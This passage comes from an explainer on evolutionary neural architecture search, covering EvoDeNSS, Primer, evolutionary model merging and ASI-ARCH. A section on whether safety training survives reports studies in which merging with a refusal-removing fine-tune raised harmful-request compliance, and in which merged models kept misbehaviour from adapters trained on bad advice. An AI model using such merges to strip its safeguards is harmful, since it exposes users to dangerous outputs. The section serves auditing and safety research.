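EvoDeNSS trains its encoders without labels but selects them by their accuracy on labelled images, so human labels influence which layers survive in every generation. The structure is therefore fitted to distinguishing the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a different downstream task might have led to a different network.

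In the "10 percent" condition, the self-supervised search actually used labels for 18,500 images, or 37 percent of the training images. It used 3,500 to train the final layer and 15,000 to measure fitness. The supervised search used the same total, with 3,500 for training, 10,000 for deciding when to stop training and 5,000 for fitness. The comparison is therefore fair in the number of labels used, but it doesn't show how well either search would work with labels for only a tenth of the images.

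That person would have to measure fitness with far fewer images. With 500 images, an accuracy of 66 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points with 15,000. Many mutations probably change accuracy by less than 2 points, so the search would often keep the wrong candidate.

In their later survey, Vinhas and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to work with few labels should keep to the same limit on labels during the search and afterwards. Selecting networks without any labels is hard with Barlow Twins, because the search would have to rely on that method's loss, which they distrust.

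Other pretext tasks avoid this problem. Garcia-Garcia, Morales-Reyes and Escalante's *Progressive Self-supervised Multi-objective NAS for Image Classification* (2024) searches for small networks that could serve several tasks. Each candidate learns to recognise whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and its performance on that task guides the search, so selection needs no human labels. The method uses labels only afterwards, when it retrains the best network from scratch as an ordinary classifier. Whether such label-free scores rank architectures correctly is a separate question.

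### Later work

Vinhas and colleagues also planned to evolve the projector, the image alterations and the downstream network. The public code, cdvetal's *EvoDENSS*, lists a mode with an evolvable projector but includes no results for it, so there are no newer results that directly follow up the self-supervised accuracies from 2024.

Evolutionary search with labeled data has advanced further. NERO-Net, also from the University of Coimbra, extends Fast-DENSER, which EvoDeNSS builds on too. It is meant to find networks that resist adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Valentim and colleagues ran it five times for 100 generations, with four children per generation and 10 to 30 minutes of training per candidate. The fitness score combined accuracy on ordinary and altered images.

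During the search, the best candidate classified 87.49 percent of the ordinary images correctly. This was barely more than the best supervised EvoDeNSS run reached with two minutes of training, though the two results are for different sets of images and the candidate also had to meet a second goal. After 350 passes over the full training set, the same architecture averaged 93.47 percent on the test images. Most of the improvement over 2024 therefore came from training the finished design for longer.

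Valentim and colleagues also gave the search a head start by beginning every run from a known architecture, NSGA-Net. Under the same long training, NSGA-Net reached 95.55 percent accuracy with 3.37 million weights, while its evolved descendant had 26.72 million. The descendant resisted the simple attack used in the search better, keeping 47.88 percent of its correct answers, compared with 39.73 percent for NSGA-Net. A stronger attack reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero.

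Preliminary searches had also produced networks that gave the same answer for nearly every image. These networks could score well without learning the task, even though the fitness measure used human labels throughout. The robustness score counted only images that a network had classified correctly before the attack, and a network that always answers "cat" gets the cats right and is hard to push towards another answer. Valentim and colleagues added a check that penalises such networks.

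## Evolving a language model's building block: Primer

EvoDeNSS trained its networks without labels but needed labels to choose between them. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) avoided this by using next-word prediction both to train candidates and to choose between them. Each candidate's fitness was its perplexity on text held back from training. The researchers, who worked at Google, were searching for a version of the Transformer that costs less to train.

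### The Transformer block as a program

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks that have the same design but different weights.

A Transformer block begins with self-attention, which moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, and averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. Several attention heads do this side by side with different weights. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately:

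FFN(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x)

The matrix W₁ expands the list, the ReLU function max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with 0, and W₂ shrinks the list back to its original length. The block adds the output of attention to its input, and later does the same for the feed-forward network. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a steady range.

Earlier searches mostly rearranged ready-made parts such as whole attention layers. For Primer, So and colleagues instead wrote the block as a program of basic operations in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The search could use 39 operations, including addition, squaring, sine, matrix multiplication and convolutions of several widths. Each instruction consists of an operation, the earlier results it uses as inputs and, where necessary, a constant or an output size. ReLU, for example, is the operation MAX with the constant 0. The Transformer block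 takes 37 instructions.

A mutation deletes, inserts or replaces an instruction, changes one of its fields, swaps two instructions, or alters a constant or size that several instructions share. The program makes these choices at random, unlike later systems that use a language model to propose changes. If the mutated block computes the same thing as its parent, the program mutates it again.

Instructions can also form subprograms, which other instructions call by name. A subprogram returns the result of its last instruction. ReLU was a subprogram in the starting program, so inserting a single instruction, SQUARE, after MAX was enough to produce the search's most useful change.

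People fixed everything outside the block, including the training settings. The program also resized every candidate to between 32 and 38 million weights, so none could win by being much larger. A safeguard also kept candidates from using information about later tokens. Without it, a block could have reached a nearly perfect perplexity by copying the token it was supposed to predict, but it would have been useless for writing text.

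### Removing the oldest candidate

The search used regularized evolution, a method introduced in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). It keeps a population of constant size, 100 programs for Primer. At each step, it draws 10 programs at random, mutates the fittest and scores the child. The child then replaces the oldest program, regardless of that program's fitness.

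The fittest program has about a 10 percent chance of being in each draw and stays in the population for 100 steps, so it becomes a parent about ten times. After that, its design survives only through its descendants. Like the retraining of the parent in EvoDeNSS, this limits the damage from lucky scores, because a design that did well by chance will usually have mediocre children, and its line will die out.

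According to the 2018 paper, which describes evolution as simply "random search plus selection", frequent renewal also keeps the population more varied. The Primer search went through about 25,000 candidates, replacing its whole population about 250 times.

### Perplexity on a fixed budget

So and colleagues wanted the lowest perplexity after 24 hours of training on a TPUv2, one of Google's machine-learning chips. A slower block completes fewer training steps in that time, so it has to learn more from each step to reach the same perplexity. Final perplexity therefore reflects both speed and learning per step, and the search needs no separate measure of efficiency. For example, a change that doubles the time per step but triples what the model learns from each step will raise fitness.

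The useful changes in Primer slowed training slightly. The original Transformer ran 22.4 steps a second and reached a perplexity of 35.44 after 1.9 million steps. With the two best changes, it ran 21.0 steps a second but reached a lower perplexity of 33.53 after 1.8 million steps.

The Evolved Transformer came from a 2019 search by an overlapping team that set no time limit. The search compared candidates after equal numbers of training steps, so it did not penalize slow ones. When So and colleagues later tested the Evolved Transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, it learned more per step than the original Transformer but was so much slower that it needed slightly more computation to reach the same perplexity.

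A time limit has a drawback too, because it ties fitness to particular chips and software. An operation that runs slowly only because nobody has written efficient code for it will score poorly.

### Hurdles and the cost of the search

Training every candidate for 24 hours would have taken 25,000 chip-days. To reduce this, So and colleagues first cut the longest run to 7 hours, because the original Transformer came within 90 percent of its 24-hour perplexity in that time. They then set four hurdles. At each one, a candidate continued only if its fitness was in the top half. Otherwise, it stopped training and kept its current score.

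| Training period (minutes) | Candidates that reach it | Length (minutes) | Average cost per candidate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.5 | all | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 13.5 to 40.6 | 1 in 2 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| 40.6 to 94.8 | 1 in 4 | 54.2 | 13.5 |
| 94.8 to 203.2 | 1 in 8 | 108.4 | 13.5 |
| 203.2 to 420 | 1 in 16 | 216.8 | 13.5 |

Each period is twice as long as the one before, but half as many candidates reach it, so every period uses the same total compute. The average candidate trained for about 68 minutes instead of 420, which So and colleagues report as a 6.25-fold reduction in compute. Lowering the maximum training time from 24 hours to 7 reduced compute by another factor of 24/7, or 3.43. Together, the two changes reduced it by a factor of about 21, to 1,145.8 chip-days. The researchers then retrained the best 100 candidates on the full task to pick the winner, which at 24 hours each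 would add another 100 chip-days.

The 7-hour limit is based on how fast the original Transformer learns, but a different block might start slowly and later overtake it. Median fitness improved during the search at every training length, which suggests that early scores were informative. But this can't show how many such slow starters the first hurdle removed after less than 14 minutes. David So and colleagues did not add a fifth hurdle because it would have moved the first one to under ten minutes, where they found the scores too noisy.

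### How open-ended the search was

So and colleagues call their search space open-ended because its programs can express far more than variants of the Transformer. Most of these programs are useless, though. When the researchers generated random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training.

Regularized evolution normally starts from a random population, as *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space* (2021) describes. The Primer search instead started from copies of the Transformer, with subprograms for familiar concepts such as attention, ReLU and normalisation. In small trials, So and colleagues compared the two starting points and concluded that searching the space was infeasible without a strong one.

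In practice, the search tried variations on a design that people had already spent years improving. The winning design still has attention heads, a feed-forward network and residual connections around both. The starting program was therefore a better guide to the outcome than the list of permitted operations.

The freedom to edit small operations still mattered. The Evolved Transformer's search space treated components such as attention as fixed units, so it could not represent any of Primer's modifications except changes of size. In a narrow search, people's assumptions determine which designs are possible. The Primer search built many of those assumptions into the starting design instead, where mutations could undo them one at a time.

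### Squared ReLU and depthwise convolution

The most effective change squares the output of ReLU:

f(x) = max(0, x)²

An input of −2 still gives 0, but 0.5 now gives 0.25 and 3 gives 9. Squaring shrinks positive signals below 1 and amplifies those above 1. It also makes the function similar to a gated unit, in which the network multiplies two different projections of the same input. One such unit, ReGLU, computes Ux · max(0, Vx), where U and V are weight matrices. If U and V are equal, the result is max(0, Ux)², which is squared ReLU and needs only one matrix.

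The other useful change adds a short convolution after the projections that produce queries, keys and values. For channel c, meaning one position in a token's list of numbers, the new query at token t is:

q′ₜ,꜀ = a꜀ qₜ,꜀ + b꜀ qₜ₋₁,꜀ + d꜀ qₜ₋₂,꜀

The model learns the weights a꜀, b꜀ and d꜀ separately for each channel, which is why the operation is called depthwise convolution. Primer applies the same operation to keys and values. With this convolution, the query for "York" in the phrase "New York" would already contain some information about "New" before attention compares it with any key. Wider convolutions did not help and sometimes made the model worse.

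### Leftovers, and how ablation exposed them

The winning program has 53 instructions, compared with 37 for the Transformer, and the two useful changes account for only a few of the additional ones. To find out what the rest did, So and colleagues ran insertion tests, which added one change at a time to an ordinary Transformer, and ablation tests, which removed one change at a time from Primer. They ran both in two software libraries, because a change that helps in only one may depend on a quirk of that library.

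| Change in the evolved program | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Squared ReLU | Helped in every test |
| Depthwise convolution | Helped in every test |
| Feed-forward network that expands the list 12 times instead of 4 | Helped in every test at 35 million weights, but less useful in larger models |
| Normalisation after the feed-forward network | Helped in some cases |
| Queries computed from the keys | Usually hurt |
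| Multiplying hidden values by −1.12 | No meaningful effect |

The multiplication by −1.12 comes directly after the convolutions. Convolution weights −1.12 times as large would give the same output, so training can compensate for the constant. The multiplication is probably left over from a useful step, since the Transformer's program multiplies by 0.12 to scale its attention scores. Another leftover adds the output of attention to the block's running total twice, which So and colleagues call "essentially a functional no-op". Training can compensate for this too, by halving the weights.

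There was little selection pressure to remove such instructions because they took almost no time to run. Selection can even keep harmful instructions. The rule that computes queries from keys usually made models worse, but a child inherits its parent's whole program, so a bad change can spread alongside a good one.

Some leftovers are hard to recognise by testing. To normalise a list of numbers, the Transformer uses the average of (x − μ)², where μ is the list's mean. The evolved program uses the average of x(x − μ), which is equal because deviations from the mean add up to zero. So and colleagues describe this as a custom normalisation that is "not always effective", but any difference the tests found must have come from rounding or from chance variation between runs.

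Another change, which applied learned factors to the attention weights, lowered perplexity on the fixed-length texts used in the search. The researchers dropped it because it can't handle texts of varying length.

Removing changes one at a time can also mislead, since two changes may have the same effect or work only together. For this reason, So and colleagues built Primer-EZ, an ordinary Transformer with only squared ReLU and the convolutions added. On the search task it reached a perplexity of 33.53, compared with 33.77 for the full Primer, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The two changes were enough to explain the gain on that task, although the full Primer did better in some other set-ups.

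### The gains reported in 2021

So and colleagues then trained much larger models. The table shows how much computation models with 537 million weights needed to reach given perplexities on C4. T5 is an earlier Google Transformer, and T5++ adds three improvements that people had already designed, including SwiGLU, another gated unit.

| Model | Perplexity | Chip-hours (TPUv3) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 13.25 | 15,700 |
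| T5++ | 13.25 | 4,600 |
| Primer | 13.25 | 3,800 |
| T5++ | 12.69 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 12.69 | 8,300 |
| Primer | 12.35 | 17,300 |

Primer matched T5 with 4.2 times less computation. Most of that saving was available without a search, because T5++ needed 3.4 times less computation than T5. Primer needed 1.2 times less computation than T5++ to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and 2 times less to reach 12.69. The ratio grows because perplexity falls more slowly as training continues, so a small difference in quality corresponds to a large difference in training time. As So and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher could inflate such a ratio by training the older model for longer than necessary.

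The researchers compared 1.9-billion-weight versions of Primer and a Transformer similar to a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Primer reached the same perplexity, 14.3, with a third of the computation. With equal computation, it reached 13.5 and did better on 15 of 27 language tasks, worse on 2 and about the same on the other 10. Matching this one Transformer with Primer saved about nine times as much computation as the search had used. However, this Transformer lacked the improvements in T5++, which had narrowed Primer's advantage at the smaller size.

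The advantage also depended on the pretext task. When the models had to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, a version of Primer-EZ was only about as good as a Transformer with the T5++ improvements.

### Squared ReLU in later models

Later model builders did not adopt Primer as a whole, and most replaced the ReLU in the original Transformer's feed-forward network with an activation function other than Primer's squared ReLU. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes a replacement for SwiGLU, still describes it as widely used, but warns that it can grow like x² for large inputs and produce extreme values during training. Squared ReLU grows at the same rate, so it may well share this problem.

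So and colleagues had found squared ReLU better than the gated units, but later comparisons did not confirm this. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) trained models of about 1.3 billion weights with four activation functions, adjusting the layer widths to keep the number of weights equal. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 50.48 percent for squared ReLU, 50.53 for SwiGLU, 50.36 for ReGLU and 48.85 for ordinary ReLU. Squaring therefore improved on ordinary ReLU but only matched the gated units that people had designed.

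The chip maker NVIDIA did adopt squared ReLU. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model with 31.6 billion weights that uses this activation function in its mixture-of-experts layers, where only a few of many small feed-forward networks process each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents a model from the same family with 550 billion weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Lightning started from Nano's trained weights, so it presumably uses squared ReLU too.

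Two NVIDIA researchers, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), have since found evidence against this choice. In *Training nGPT*, they compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at six model sizes from 1 to 30 billion weights. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size, and its advantage in training loss grew from 0.42 percent in the smallest model to 0.99 percent in the largest. SwiGLU ran up to 5 percent slower, but they estimate that its lower loss would save 15 to 20 percent of training overall. They used a variant of the Nemotron 3 design that keeps weights and activations at a fixed length, so the result may not hold exactly for the standard version.

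### Short convolutions in later models

Short convolutions spread more widely, though partly from another source. A layer outlined in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) has a convolution after each of the query, key and value projections, as in Primer. The layer belongs to a group of designs, often called linear models, that replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) credits Primer with using convolutions at this point in a Transformer but traces those in several linear models to H3, a different design. A later model that uses them therefore did not necessarily take them from Primer.

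Allen-Zhu also tested the idea at length in Part 4.1 of the same series, which introduced Canon layers. These layers mix each token with the three before it at up to four points in a block, including the one Primer uses. Even simple random averaging of neighbouring tokens was highly effective on the paper's artificial tasks. The benefit seems to come mainly from giving each token direct access to its neighbours, and the exact form of the convolution seems to matter less.

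In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained Transformers with up to 8 billion weights. Those with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison, and at the largest size they reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about 30 percent less training text. These models had Canon layers at all four positions and also encoded word order differently, so the comparison does not isolate Primer's contribution. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion weights and a tenth of the text, chance variation had hidden the gain. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, now have short convolutions in their attention layers, Inkling on keys and values and Marin on keys only.

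These experiments also show how much results under a fixed time budget depend on software. In the Primer tests, adding the convolutions slowed training by about 6 percent. Allen-Zhu used code that merges the convolution into a neighbouring operation and measured training steps 0.8 to 2 percent faster than without it. The change would have scored better in the same search if efficient code had existed.

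The results raise a more serious doubt about using perplexity as fitness. At 8 billion weights, every linear model that Allen-Zhu trained had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard Transformer, so a search ranking them by perplexity would have kept the linear models. But when the models had to recall one of five birth years from a text containing 2,000 tokens of unrelated material, the best linear model of that size was right 68 percent of the time, compared with more than 97 percent for the Transformers. The Primer search could not have detected such a weakness, because its candidates processed at most 64 tokens at once.

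## Evolving new networks from parts of trained ones: model merging

The Primer search trained about 25,000 candidates and discarded nearly all of them. Model merging builds candidates from networks that are already trained, so the search only has to test them. People had long merged models by hand, choosing recipes by intuition, and merged models came to dominate a public leaderboard of open language models. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary search to choose the recipes instead. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, in January 2025.

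Akiba and colleagues built new networks from language models that had learned by next-word prediction and then received further training, called fine-tuning, in Japanese or mathematics. All of this training was finished before the search began. They searched two spaces, one of ways to mix the weights of several models and the other of paths through the models' layers.

### Mixing weights

The source models all descend from one base model, Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Subtracting the base's weights from those of a fine-tuned descendant gives a task vector τ, a list of everything that fine-tuning changed. A merge adds a multiple of each task vector to the base:

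θ = θ_base + Σₖ λₖ τₖ

Suppose models A and B each have three layers, with one weight per layer. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | Base weight | Change in A | Change in B | λ for A | λ for B | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The search looks for good values of the six λs. In a real model, each λ applies to millions of weights at once.

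Changes from different models can interfere with each other, so Akiba and colleagues used two existing methods to reduce the interference. DARE sets a random share of each model's changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where some of the remaining changes would raise a weight and others would lower it, keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. Each source model therefore has both a λ and a density, which is the share of its changes that the merge keeps.

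The optimiser is CMA-ES, which ELo also used. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It also adjusts the correlations between the numbers it is searching over, so that later draws favour combinations of changes that have worked.

The method allows different settings for every layer, but finer settings brought no notable improvement with the limited data available. The winning merge had one λ and one density for each of three source models, six numbers in all. The search tried 1,000 candidates in generations of nine. The evolved λs were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the models' changes instead of averaging them. The Japanese model had the highest density, perhaps because it had received much more training beyond the base model and so had more changes worth keeping.

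### Choosing a path through the layers

The second search changes the architecture and keeps the weights fixed. At each of T steps, the data can pass through any one of the M available layers or skip the step, which gives (M + 1)ᵀ paths. With two 32-layer models and 60 steps, there would be 65⁶⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹.

In early trials, repeating or reordering layers often damaged the model. Akiba and colleagues therefore listed all the layers of model A, followed by all those of model B, and repeated this list r times. The search determines only which entries to include, so if the two models have M layers in total, there are 2ᴹʳ settings. With 64 layers and three repetitions, that is 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. CMA-ES works with continuous numbers, so it assigns one to each entry, and the path includes the layer if its number is positive.

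For the two three-layer models, with the list written twice, a candidate might look like this:

| Pass | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Second | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The path is A1 → A2 → B2 → A3. The second pass allows the return from B2 to A3. Choosing freely at each of 12 steps would give 7¹² paths, almost 14 billion, while the 12 switches have 4,096 settings. The switches cannot produce some paths, such as any that uses A2 three times.

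In this path, B2 receives the output of A2, but it was trained on the output of B1, so the numbers may be too large or too small for it. The program therefore multiplies them by a factor that depends on the pair of layers, say 0.8 for A2 → B2. CMA-ES evolves these factors along with the switches. The factor stays at 1 between layers that were already neighbours, such as A1 and A2, so the search can't use the factors to tune an original model. In a test with larger models, the final accuracy was 34.0 percent with the factors and 26.4 percent without them.

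Every path also had to begin with model A's first layer and end with its last. Like the Primer search, this search started from a design that already worked, with A's layers switched on in the first pass, because a random stack of layers usually produces nonsense. It ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates each.

### Japanese mathematics and images

Fitness was accuracy on 1,069 mathematics problems that Akiba and colleagues had translated into Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The search therefore relied on labelled answers, although it trained no weights on them. The table shows accuracy on 250 separate problems and the average score on nine general tests of Japanese.

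| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best result from fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved weights, then evolved path | 55.2 | 66.2 |

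Most of the gain came from mixing weights. With 250 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the extra 3.2 points from the path search could be due to chance. Akiba and colleagues also tried the source models in every order and reported the best result, which probably makes the path search look slightly better than it is. The merged model scored 52.0 percent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (50.4) and well below GPT-4 (78.8).

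The standard merge was a single attempt, whereas the evolved merge was the best of 1,000 attempts, as scored on the problems used for the search. A fairer test of evolution would also have scored 1,000 random recipes. Random search might have done nearly as well, since there were only six numbers to set.

Part of the improvement came from language, since a mathematics model scored nothing for correct reasoning in English. But the merged models also solved some problems that all three source models had failed to solve.

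In a second experiment, the researchers merged the Japanese model with the language part of LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about images. They scored answers by their overlap with a reference answer and gave zero to answers that were not in Japanese. On 500 questions, LLaVA scored 14.3, a standard TIES merge 16.0 and the evolved merge 19.7. On 50 harder questions about Japanese scenes, LLaVA scored 41.1, the TIES merge 46.5 and the evolved merge 51.2, while an existing Japanese image model scored 40.5. The TIES merge, which used no search, achieved about half of the evolved merge's gain over LLaVA on the harder set.

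### Evolving the boundaries: M2N2

In the first method, people decided which weights shared a λ. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), a follow-up from Sakana AI, lets evolution move the boundaries between these groups of weights. Its algorithm, M2N2, keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them, using a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing share. If the mix is 70 percent parent A and 30 percent parent B before the split, the shares are swapped after it. The child joins the archive if it beats the worst model there. Since children can become parents, later models can have many boundaries.

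M2N2 also makes models compete for training problems. A model's fitness is

f(θ) = Σⱼ cⱼ s(xⱼ | θ) / (zⱼ + ε)

where s is its score on problem xⱼ, zⱼ is the archive's total score on that problem, cⱼ is the amount of fitness available and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ten models solve a problem worth 1, each receives 0.1, while a model that alone solves another receives the full 1. This keeps specialists in the archive. When choosing a second parent, the algorithm favours models that solve problems the first one fails, which the researchers call attraction.

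They merged a mathematics model with one trained to shop on a simulated website. Each search had 1,000 evaluations, and the merged scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Shopping parent | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| CMA-ES, one mixing share per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
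| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |

M2N2 had the best average because it kept nearly all of the shopping ability, but it lost almost half of the mathematical ability. The split points added about 2 points. Attraction added less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

As of 2026, merging is a routine way to combine open models. Sakana AI (2024) reports that evolutionary merging is available in two common software packages, mergekit and Optuna Hub. The company's list of its research on self-improving AI now includes agents that rewrite their code but not merging. Merging still works only for fairly similar models. Abrantes and colleagues note that it becomes impractical when fine-tuning has moved models far from their base, and that no standard measure of compatibility exists. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning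 LLMs Through Model Merge* also found that merged models of 7 to 70 billion weights may produce stretches of degenerate text even when overall performance appears to improve.

### Whether safety training survives

Akiba and colleagues selected only for correct answers, and they warn that their study did not cover alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. A merged model may keep a parent's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but selection does not protect that tendency unless the fitness score measures it.

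Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured how merging affects refusals. They merged each of three safety-trained models with either a mathematics skill or a fine-tune that removes refusals, using four methods and five mixing strengths. For each of the 120 merged models, they counted how many of 400 harmful requests it complied with.

Before merging, Qwen complied with 20 percent of requests and Llama with 17 percent. Adding the mathematics skill lowered these rates to 9 and 7 percent at best, though Ma and colleagues trace most of the apparent improvement to errors in scoring copyright requests. Adding the refusal-removing fine-tune raised them to as much as 61 and 54 percent. Mistral started at 48 percent, and both additions raised its rate, to between 51 and 65 percent. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so an auditor would learn more from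 knowing the parent models than the method. Ma and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on a fixed set of requests differed widely in how well they resisted people who adapt their requests, and the weakness often came from the original model.

Even when both parent models have safety training, the merged model can lose part of it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-1B, in two ways. One version learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and was right 77 percent of the time. The other learned to refuse harmful requests and did so 88 percent of the time. They then merged the two versions in equal shares, using four methods. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of harmful requests, but their grading accuracy was at most 12.9 percent.

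Refusal training had used about 29 times as much data as grading training and had moved the weights of each layer four to five times as far, which probably explains why refusal dominated the merged model. But cutting the refusal data to the same amount did not restore the grading ability. Three methods still scored 10.5 percent or less on grading, and the fourth reached only 20 percent while its refusals fell to 29 percent. The experiment covers one small model and only equal shares, so a search over the shares might find a better balance, though its fitness function would have to include both abilities. An auditor should in any case repeat each parent's tests on the merged model.

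Merged models can also keep unwanted behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied adapters, small sets of weight changes that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. Adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model kept 83 to 96 percent of this broader misbehaviour when they merged a medical adapter with a financial one. About 1 percent remained when they merged a harmful adapter with a harmless one in equal shares.

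The specific harm faded more slowly. With the harmless adapter making up 40 percent of the mixture, one model kept 10 percent of its broad misbehaviour but 37 percent of its bad medical advice. An auditor who asked only general questions might therefore pass a model that still gave dangerous answers about medicine. An auditor who knew what each parent was trained on would know which specific questions to ask.

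Tests of the parents also can't set an upper limit on what the child can do. In Akiba's experiment, the best parent scored 30 percent on Japanese mathematics and the child scored 52 percent. The skills for that task already existed separately in the parents, so an auditor should look for dangerous tasks that need one skill from each. Zhou and Rodolà did find one ability that merging failed to create. An adapter trained on two tasks together could recover a secret word from another model's internal activity 23.7 percent of the time, whereas adapters trained on one task each managed at most 9.5 percent, and merging them gave at most 12.6 percent.

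*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a safety-trained model with its own base model adds no new risk, because the public base model sets a floor for safety. In the paper's experiments with such merges, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base's level, while scores on hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. The argument does not extend to merges with a third model, which may bring in behaviour that the base never had.

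### Finding the parents from the weights

An auditor can use the test results of a merged model's parents only after identifying those parents. More than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, have no documented parent, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Without a lineage record, it may still be possible to identify the parents from the model's weights.

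The modelDNA tool reads a small sample of a model's weights, always from the same positions, and compares it with samples from known models. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time, and it falsely matched none of 107 unrelated pairs.

It can also estimate the recipe of a merge. If y is the sample from the merged model and xᵢ the sample from candidate parent i, then

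y ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ, with Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

and the tool finds the shares αᵢ that fit best. The parents' weights are nearly identical because they share a base, which would make a direct fit unreliable. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the tool subtract the base and compare only the changes from fine-tuning, which usually differ much more. For one merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because two parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

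The tool needs a list of candidates that includes the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left one model's true parent off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. The list should also include the base, whose share is negative in a merge like Akiba's, where the λs add up to more than 1.

modelDNA does not handle evolved paths, because it rejects merges that change the number of layers. The layers in an evolved path keep their original weights, so comparing each one with the layers of candidate models should reveal where it came from, but the tool does not do this.

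Other methods are narrower. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested whether two models share an ancestor and perfectly separated descendants from independent models in its main benchmarks. Its score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses that question for models already known to be related.

None of these methods can trace distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, because the new model inherits none of the other's weights. Someone can also hide a model's origin by rearranging its weights without changing what it computes, which defeats three of the four signals that modelDNA uses. Failing to find a model's parent is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

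## Letting a language model propose the changes: ASI-ARCH

Primer's mutations were random, and the search went through about 25,000 candidates to find two changes that clearly helped. A language model trained on human-written code can propose better changes. According to *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), Evolution through Large Models used a language model as the mutation step in a search over programs. EvoPrompting, which David So of the Primer team co-wrote in 2023, applied the idea to neural network code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines language models that rewrite programs, automatic scoring and evolutionary selection. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, and with faster code for computing attention. The paper also points out that each AlphaEvolve trial usually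 changed a single function and got a clear score at once, whereas a new architecture needs hours of training before anyone can judge it.

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, published in July 2025 and revised in October 2026, Liu, Nan and colleagues took on this slower problem with a system called ASI-ARCH. The system uses next-word prediction to train each candidate's weights and to compute part of its fitness score. The language models that run the search were also pretrained on next-word prediction.

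### How the system designs and tests a candidate

ASI-ARCH redesigns linear attention, the layer that linear models use in place of ordinary attention. It starts from DeltaNet, a human design whose running summary is a matrix S that links keys to values. For each token t, with key k and value v, DeltaNet updates the matrix:

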